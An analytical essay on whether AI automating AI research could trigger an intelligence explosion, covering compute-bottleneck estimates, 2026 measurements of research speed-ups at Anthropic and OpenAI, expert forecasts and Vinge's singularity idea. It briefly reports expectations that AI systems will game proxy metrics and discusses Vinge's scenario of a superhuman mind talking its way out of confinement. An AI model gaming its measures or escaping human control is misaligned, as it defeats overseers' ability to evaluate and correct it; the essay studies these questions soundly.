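Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what σ implies for a loop on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, progress keeps accelerating whenever r is above 1, as in the simpler model. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to be above 2. If σ is below 1, progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, even a fixed team of humans would eventually produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. With σ below 1, progress could still speed up for a while before it reached the limit in the table.

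### Estimating σ from laboratories' spending

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ from how four companies divided their spending between researchers and chips. When chips get cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace researchers with chips should buy far more computing per researcher. If each 1 percent change in relative prices changes computing per researcher by 2 percent, σ is 2.

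Their data covered DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, one per company per year. In the first version of the model, where raw computing power is what matters, they estimated σ at 2.58. At that value, labour would be an excellent substitute for computing, and a limited supply of chips would not prevent an explosion.

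In the second version, progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. That number is research computing divided by training computing, multiplied by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If results from a model a thousandth of the full size are good enough, the factor is 1,000. Here the estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can run extra experiments.

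The two versions give different results because the price of computing fell while the price of a full-sized experiment rose. Companies came to spend a larger share of their money on computing. If computing was getting cheaper, they seem to have been switching to a cheaper option, which suggests that computing can replace labour. But if each useful experiment was getting more expensive, even relative to wages, they were paying more for something they couldn't do without.

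Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right, and the data are too weak to settle the question. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The second version therefore assumes a constant number of full-sized experiments, even though that number is one of the two inputs it is meant to study. They admit this estimate could be badly wrong.

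The assumption also weakens their main argument against the first version. They argue that if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the calculation shouldn't change the estimate of σ, yet the estimate changes completely. But they had calculated research compute from training compute, so the added variable was already part of the quantity they were trying to explain. A large change is therefore unsurprising and reveals little about σ.

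Even a perfect estimate from these years might not apply to an intelligence explosion, because companies were giving each researcher more and more computing power, whereas an explosion on fixed hardware would give each AI researcher far less. A laboratory may manage with half as much computing power per researcher but not with a nine-hundredth. But Whitfill and Wu hold the extrapolation factor constant, and AI might improve it. If AI researchers could learn as much from models a ten-thousandth of the full size as people learn from models a thousandth of the size, they could run ten times as many experiments on the same chips.

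### The time a training run takes

A laboratory with enough chips may still have to wait months for a new model to finish training. Eth and Davidson treat this wait and the limited number of experiments as the two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. They answer that better algorithms make training more efficient, so AI could keep shortening the training runs.

A laboratory can use a gain in efficiency either to finish a training run sooner or to train a better model, so shortening a run means giving up some of the improvement in the model. Suppose a run takes 90 days and researchers make training four times as efficient between one run and the next. If every run still takes 90 days, the effective amount of training rises fourfold each time, and the sixth run brings it to 1,024 times the starting level after 18 months. If the laboratory instead halves the length of each successive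 run, the runs take 90 days, then 45, then about 22, and the effective amount of training only doubles each time. It then needs eleven runs to reach the same level, but it finishes them all in six months.

The eleventh run, though, would last about two hours. Researchers would have to find another fourfold gain in that time, and engineers would have to prepare the data, start the run and check the result. Long before then, the laboratory would probably have reached a minimum generation time of the kind Ord describes. The workaround could make the first few generations much faster, but it couldn't keep shortening them indefinitely.

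A fourfold gain per run would also be hard to achieve. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1 percent. Halving the training time would take about 69 such discoveries.

Developers can avoid some long training runs by improving a model after its main training. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often raised performance in a particular field as much as using five times the training compute. These changes take much less time than training a model from scratch, but the gains probably run out if the underlying model never changes.

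Training is only part of the delay before an improvement in AI speeds up research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole delay, including the time spent testing the new system. It also allows for gains that are lost along the way, for instance because a method that worked in a small experiment fails in a large model. Suppose each improvement would lead to 1.5 more of the same size if none of the gains were lost. A longer delay would slow this loop but not stop it. If more than a third of the gains were lost, each improvement would lead to less than one more on average, and the loop would die out.

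### Is the loop too weak?

The writer and technologist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is far below this threshold. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid AI progress, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who until 2026 thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, wrote one of the best-known replies to such doubts. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts superintelligence by 2030, arguing that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI has suddenly become very good. He responded to readers' criticisms eleven days later in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

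Patel can counter the claim that the loop is weak with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI. This is good evidence that AI already speeds up research. But a doubling is possible at every value of σ in the table, so the finding doesn't show whether the speed-up will continue.

Naam's factor of five to ten is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point of AI capability raised research productivity by about 9 percent when 15 percent was needed, which is a gap of less than a factor of two. They thought 9 percent was probably too high, but the true figure would have to be as low as 3 percent to produce even the low end of Naam's range.

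### Many agents, few experiments

Naam cites figures from OpenAI, where AI use per researcher, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. On average, each doubling of AI use came with about 7 percent more experiments.

This could mean that most of the AI's work was of little use, as Naam thinks. It could also mean that OpenAI had a limited number of chips for experiments, so its researchers used AI to choose better experiments and analyse the results better. A count of experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Both count against a rapid intelligence explosion, but if the second is right, we still don't know how much better the chosen experiments became.

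In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam adds that running many agents at once helps them solve problems faster but does much less to help them solve *harder* ones. *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 Interconnects essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, suggests why. Copies of similar models tend to come up with similar solutions, and someone has to direct them. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day.

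An AI manager might not have this problem, although Lambert expects AI to run into it eventually. Patel's best counterexample is mathematics, where AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Many people attribute this to a large swarm of agents. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that more agents help only with easy problems.

The comparison with AI research is weaker than it looks, however. An agent can check a proof with the same kind of reasoning it used to find it, or with a proof-checking program that needs little compute, but it has to train a model to check a new training method. Ten thousand agents can try ten thousand approaches to a proof at once, but if each has an idea for a better training method, they may have to wait for chips to test them.

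### Can AI tell when AI is getting better?

Lambert first objects that agents do well when they have one number to improve, but leading researchers have to balance many. Agents can already run small experiments to lower a model's test loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee that people will find the model more useful. Lambert thinks most of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without making the model worse at something else. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about "AutoML", software that searched automatically for better model designs, and says it never changed his job.

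Cindy Wu, a reader, made a related objection to Patel. She argued that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can improve without cheating.

Patel answers that good measures already exist. Test loss is the basis of progress in the main phase of training, and he proposes others that don't depend on any particular method, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He also argues that learning methods spread beyond the problems people invented them for. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also works for images. Reasoning models started with school mathematics and simple programming and are now useful in many fields. An AI that improves only at AI research could therefore produce successors that are better at everything.

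The second half of this answer is strong, and the history of general-purpose models supports it. The first half is less convincing because some of Patel's measures would be very expensive to use. For example, he suggests testing whether an AI trained only on text up to 1700 could work out general relativity, but each attempt would need a new model trained from scratch. Even an objective measure can be too slow to guide thousands of experiments, and Wu expects AI systems to game the cheaper substitutes.

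Wu also said that Patel had passed over the problem of data. His reply was a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did in the main phase of training. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. AI researchers can do both without experts from other fields, so AI systems might be able to as well. This is a useful answer to the worry that human experts will be a bottleneck, but the study used public datasets and covered only the main phase. Later training may depend much more on expert knowledge of medicine or law.

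### Short tasks in real laboratories

Benchmarks consist mostly of tasks that a computer can grade, and Naam thinks this makes AI look much better at research than it is. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares AI companies' own data with estimates of the longest tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. For the same models, estimates based on METR's time horizon were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on September 1, the METR-based estimate was 26.7 hours. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real-world figures of about 12 and 9 minutes.

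Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but says it only has to be good at AI research. This answers complaints that AI is bad at video editing or office work. It is a much weaker answer to Naam's data, because OpenAI's figures are for research tasks.

A better reply is that a laboratory may not need 80 percent reliability. If an agent succeeds once in ten attempts and a computer can recognise the success using little computing power, the laboratory can discard the other nine. AI has made its major advances in mathematics under roughly these conditions. When checking a result takes a long training run, nine failures use a lot of computing power, so Naam's figures matter most where computing power is already scarce.

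### The complexity brake

Lambert also relies on the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. The passage Lambert quotes supports this with the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. That is poor evidence about AI, because a count per person doesn't allow for researchers who aren't people. The brake itself is much like the fishing-out term in Jones's equation, which a growing number of researchers can outweigh.

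Naam puts the point in terms of resources. Training and longer thinking bring ever smaller gains, and Anthropic has reported that stronger AI was essential just to *maintain* its current pace. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, according to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

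Patel gives a good reason to think that Allen's brake is weaker in AI than in other sciences. Laboratories can improve intelligence without understanding it, as long as they find methods that work. Patel says deep learning has advanced for a decade and a half without much new theory. AI could therefore progress by patiently trying combinations of known ideas. He cites the researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since the main parts already existed.

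If so, there may be many other useful combinations that nobody has tried. But good combinations are much easier to recognize in hindsight, and a stock of overlooked ideas can run out. AI that was very good at finding them might quickly produce several years' worth of progress, after which progress would slow. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Lambert expects something similar. He thinks AI will greatly speed up the improvement of existing methods but may not find the new ones that a further leap would need. He expects progress to look closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve.

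The shortage of chips weakens Patel's argument from speed most directly. Smith quotes Patel as saying that AI already works about ten times as fast as people and that artificial researchers would work around the clock. Each would then do roughly 40 times as much work as a person with a 40-hour week. With equal weights on labour and compute, and no extra chips for experiments, research would go about 13 times as fast if σ is 2, about 4.5 times as fast if it is 0.83, and not quite twice as fast if it is 0.5.

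## How much AI is speeding up AI research in 2026

In 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators measured how much AI was speeding up AI research. Their results range from less than twofold to 52-fold, mainly because they measured different things. The speedup is largest on single tasks with a fixed goal and shrinks as the measurement covers more of a laboratory's work.

### Tasks with a fixed goal

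The 52-fold gain comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published in June. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI and asks for a faster version that still passes the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the gain depends heavily on how slow the program is at the start, so the result doesn't imply that a real training run would go 52 times as fast. But the models and the person had the same task, so it is fair to compare them.

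Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how to get a weaker model to supervise a stronger one reliably. Solutions were scored by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 worth of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. However, they worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people. Humans also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

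### Choosing what to try next

Much of a researcher's work is deciding what to try next. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A second copy of Claude, which knew how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the human had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

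But the human had chosen badly at these moments. Anthropic also tested the models on 127 moments when the human had chosen well, and the models' suggestions were better than the human's only about 20 percent of the time. At those rates, Mythos Preview would beat the researchers overall only if the researchers chose badly more than two-thirds of the time.

Chan and colleagues report other signs of judgement. In some situations, AI systems predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. One automated system generated its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that reviewers accepted for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, although workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

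The newest models still fall short on some real work. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. In November, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its staff's work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its general index. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

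In most of the tests where AI did well, somebody had already chosen the question. Researchers writing a paper also have to decide whether a result is interesting and whether the evidence would convince a critic. An AI system could be better than experts at choosing the next experiment and still be worse at these judgments.

### Code, agents and staff estimates

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

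Thomas Kwa of METR examined what eight times as much code could imply about the speed of research. If every project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, a researcher who spends half their time coding could finish only twice as many projects, and produce only twice as much code, even if coding became instant. For code to rise eightfold under the same assumption, coding must have taken at least seven-eighths of the researcher's time before.

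More likely, engineers now have Claude write code that was not worth their own time. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error, and the engineer in charge guessed that the work would have taken a person four years. Work like this is useful, but presumably less useful than what the engineers would have done anyway. People also have to review the code Claude writes, which has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

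In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that the answers were weak evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

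Developers can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced developers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but reported in February 2026 that the results were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. METR also couldn't properly time people who ran several agents at once. It thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025.

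AI can also increase the speed of work more than its value. In a survey METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but respondents estimated that their work had become only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Both answers could be right if people use AI most on the tasks that matter least.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

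The intern still needs a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company had many more chips by then, so AI can't explain the whole increase.

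In Anthropic's September paper, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1 percent in March. If AI did that 26 percent instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. AI also helps with the other 74 percent, so the actual gain should be larger. The share's rapid rise may matter more than its present level, because each further increase raises the limit that the remaining human work places on the speed-up.

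### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of these figures shows how much faster the models themselves are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best attempt so far to find out. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, up to the end of October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

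METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's general index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

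Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests two explanations for why 1.4 is lower than the figure for Anthropic alone. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case the Anthropic figure could be right.

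Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of the public models alone are also consistent with progress having jumped once with Mythos and then continued at the old pace. He thinks the scores of newer, unreleased models rule this out. Including those scores also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI is strongest.

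Outsiders can't check the most important steps in METR's reasoning. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The missing parts include METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. The 80 percent figure is therefore the judgement of people who saw the evidence and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. It deserves some weight, but much less than a result other researchers could reproduce.

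Anthropic had described the same speed-up more cautiously, putting it at less than twofold in its public August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is scientifically meaningless given the uncertainty, but Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

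### How much faster researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, as Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If each usually contributes half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and chips are equally important, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times as much labour.

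The table repeats this calculation for the range of METR's results, giving AI credit for 80 percent of each speed-up.

| Overall pace, compared with before October 2025 | Pace if only AI's contribution counts | Software progress needed | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.08 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 6 times |
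| 2.9 times | 2.5 times | 4 times | 16 times |

Cotra's own guess is about ten times. She accounts for faster research using up the easier ideas sooner, so that AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times, which fits her estimate. But if the right overall figure is 1.4, researchers may be working less than three times as fast.

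The 1.9 figure also matters to the dispute about chips. If σ is 0.5, the lowest value in the earlier table, no amount of extra labour could more than double research effort. So if AI has made software progress 2.4 times as fast, 0.5 is too low, at least with equal weights on labour and computing. At an overall pace of 1.4 times, 0.5 would still be possible.

Estimates of how much faster labour speeds up overall progress vary widely. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that speeding up labour about fivefold would double progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take about a 40-fold gain, roughly ten times the one it observed. A fourfold gain would therefore nearly double progress on Redwood's estimate but have a small effect on Anthropic's. This makes staff surveys a poor guide to overall progress, even when the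 answers are accurate. METR's approach is better because it measures the models' progress directly and needs the conversion only to infer the speedup in labour.

### Forecasts and expert opinion

METR's report led many people to expect very advanced AI sooner. Mowshowitz puts the measured speed-up several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. He also quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's own automation figures. If that trend continues, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong, or that a bottleneck could slow progress.

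Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had already estimated in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) at least a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human help. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

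Cotra and Mowshowitz both start their forecasts from the finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic, so if 1.4 turns out to be a better figure than 1.9, both will have expected too much too soon. But some well-informed people had expected less. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's finding gives anyone with a forecast like that good reason to expect advances sooner, but one year at one company is weak evidence for predicting the year superintelligence will arrive.

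Chan and colleagues are more cautious about dates in their September paper, whose authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Clark. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and say that full automation in that time "should be taken seriously". If recent trends continue, AI could complete research projects that take a person several months by mid-2028.

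They also estimate how large an artificial workforce could be. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and AI agents use roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person a working day. That is enough for 20 million artificial researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million after allowing for uncertainty. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models, and that OpenAI would use all this capacity for research.

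If such a workforce took over and nothing else held it back, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. They use past estimates of r and an average λ of 1.4, which means that twice as many researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe, since researchers duplicate one another's work. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. Since this correction adds only about six months, the assumption that neither chips nor slow experiments would limit progress is more important.

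Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest were at other companies or nonprofits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to become very good at programming first and then take over research, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

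Company researchers may disagree with academics because they see unreleased models and internal data that academics don't, but they may also be more inclined to believe their own work is important. The interviews are not enough to distinguish these explanations. They also took place before most of the 2026 evidence existed, so the academics may since have changed their minds.

Twenty out of 25 is not a good estimate of opinion in the field, either. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who thought the subject important were probably more likely to accept. They found some participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews are more useful for the participants' reasons. For example, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems that were best at research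 to themselves. Many thought that selling access would help competitors, or that the chips would be more valuable for the company's own research. Others said that companies can't hold a model back because they have to show investors growing revenue.

### Telling a faster pace from an accelerating one

Recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, where AI helps to make better AI, clearly exists in 2026. METR pointed out in July, however, that some people reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make progress accelerate. A measured speed-up is evidence only of the broad sense. For progress to accelerate, the better AI must then raise the pace of research again.

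Suppose three laboratories keep their chips and staff fixed, and each needs a year to raise its models' ability by a certain amount. AI then halves the time for the next gain of the same size. After that, their paths separate:

| Laboratory | First gain | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lasting speed-up | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Accelerating loop | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |
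| Temporary growth spurt | 12 months | 6 months | 8 months | 11 months |

An evaluator who visited after the second gain would find that all three had doubled their pace. METR's main result is similar because it compares one recent period with one earlier period.

Progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which came from a new training method, and AI was then doing very little AI research. In a related analysis, it found an acceleration on three measures of ability but not on a fourth. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the recent speed-up comes on top of most of the earlier one. Two doublings of the pace in such a short time could be the start of a lasting acceleration, but the first is poor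 evidence for a feedback loop.

More chips or staff can also keep progress accelerating when the loop is too weak to do so alone. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change of pace at Anthropic, but the company's compute was not fixed. The clearest evidence for an accelerating loop would be a laboratory that made a series of equal gains, each in less time than the last, while its chips and staff stayed the same. If the gains came faster only when the laboratory bought more chips, the chips would be the more likely cause.

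Leading companies won't stop buying chips for an experiment, but one could give a single team a fixed number of people and chips for a year, let the team use each new model as it appeared, and record how long each successive efficiency gain of the same size took. The team couldn't borrow efficiency improvements from the rest of the company, because the result would then partly measure other people's work.

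A company could also randomly assign some teams its newest model and others the previous one. This would avoid the problem that spoiled METR's second trial, because nobody would have to work without AI. If the lead in software progress for teams with the newest model widened with each generation, AI's contribution would be growing. That would not prove that the loop accelerates, since the difficulty of finding improvements might be growing even faster. If AI did more and more of the research but equal gains still took longer, that would suggest the loop was slowing down.

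## Whether anything can be known about a world after superintelligence

Measurements of AI research can help people guess how soon superintelligence might arrive, but not what the world would be like afterwards. The strong claim of the event horizon school, one of Yudkowsky's three schools, is that nobody could work that out in advance by any method. If that is true, planning is as pointless as forecasting, because nobody could tell which actions today would lead to a better world.

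### What Vinge wrote

The claim comes from Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He called its arrival "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out what technology could really do, had once been able to set their grandest stories millions of years ahead. In Vinge's best-known phrase, they now "felt an opaque wall across the future", because careful extrapolation led to the unknowable in the near future.

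Vinge thought people could imagine a "weakly superhuman" mind fairly well, since it would be a human-like mind that ran faster. He thought strong superhumanity would be profoundly different, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit a problem. He argued that our ideas of good and evil would not fit such minds, because those ideas assume separate selves that stay the same.

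Neither the goldfish comparison nor the phrase "completely unknowable" appears in this essay, though people associate both with it. The comparison is that a goldfish understands us as little as we would understand our successors. The essay mentions rabbits, robins and chimpanzees, but only to say that humans are not their tools. Vinge used the goldfish later, in a 1998 message, *Singularity*, which compared the coming change to the difference between a human and "a chimpanzee (or a goldfish :-)". *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) records that ten years after that message he told an interviewer that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing that afternoon. The boldest wording, that things beyond the singularity are "completely unknowable", comes from an interview with Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*.

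The other missing image is the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which no light gets out. Vinge said in 1998 that he had taken "singularity" from general relativity, where a smooth, simple model fails and physicists need a more complicated one. That comparison suggests that we would need a better model, whereas an event horizon suggests that nobody outside can see anything inside. Michael Lorrey, a member of the mailing list that was discussing Vinge's idea, was already writing about the singularity's "event horizon" that year. Yudkowsky (2007) then used it as the name of a school of thought and listed Vinge as its only advocate. Others seem to have attached the label to Vinge, but he accepted it when Orban brought it up in 2008, saying he was "probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people.

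### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The best argument for the claim uses the chess computer Deep Blue:

1. Suppose you could always predict Deep Blue's next move.
2. Then you could play as well as Deep Blue, by making whatever move you predicted it would make.
3. You can't play that well, so you can't always predict its moves.

steven0461 (2012), in *Event Horizon Thesis*, a LessWrong entry, applies the same reasoning to superintelligence. Anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would be a superintelligence too.

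This is a good argument against perfect prediction, but it allows a great deal of imperfect prediction, because someone who guesses most of a program's moves may still play much worse than the program. If you have a 90 percent chance of guessing each move, you have only about a 1.5 percent chance of getting 40 in a row right. Many moves are easy to guess, such as recapturing a queen, but the moves you miss are likely to be the ones that decide the game, so a high success rate may be less useful than it sounds.

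The argument also applies only to moves, and the result is often easier to predict. By the Elo formula, a club player rated 1,500 would score about one point in 100,000 games against a program rated 3,500. The player can therefore be almost certain of losing without knowing how, and a wider gap in ability would make the loss more certain even though the program's moves would be harder to predict.

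steven0461 concludes that if we can predict a superintelligence's goals, we can predict that it will probably achieve them, even if we don't know how. Vinge made a prediction of just this kind in 1993, when he argued against keeping a superhuman mind locked up. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly than they do. Ten years of the prisoner's thinking would take about five minutes of the jailers' time. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually find some "helpful advice" that led to freedom. He didn't know what the advice would be, but he didn't need to.

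Outcomes are harder to predict with a superintelligence than with a chess program. We know Deep Blue was trying to win, because people built it to win, and we can recognise checkmate. We might not know what a superintelligence wants, and even if we did, we might not know what achieving it would look like. If several superintelligences of similar ability wanted incompatible things, we couldn't predict which would succeed just from knowing all their goals.

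### Bostrom on goals

In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to examine Vinge's idea more critically, and thirteen sent comments (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge replied to them, and a two-week public discussion followed on the Extropians mailing list, which attracted enthusiasts for radical future technology. Vinge noticed that the most common criticism was of his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, rather than the objection he was used to hearing, that machines would never match human minds.

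Nick Bostrom pointed out that this is a strong claim, because it means that people know little about the world after superintelligence and can't know more. He argued that anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the transition go well. The claim could still be true, but it is hard to hold it and also give advice, as Vinge did. Vinge wrote in 1993 that humans were free to set the initial conditions, and he told Orban that what people did during a slow transition would affect the outcome. That freedom is useful only if someone can tell, at least roughly, which initial conditions are good.

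Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, so this prediction doesn't require much knowledge of the superintelligence's goals. Vinge had suggested to Kelly that we see no aliens because advanced civilisations become too weird for anyone to interact with, and Bostrom disagreed. The suggestion is also awkward for Vinge's own position, because it works only if all such civilisations are weird in a way that leaves no sign we would recognise, which is quite a definite claim about what superintelligences do. In his 1998 replies, Vinge said that the tendency of intelligent species to destroy themselves would better explain why we see no aliens.

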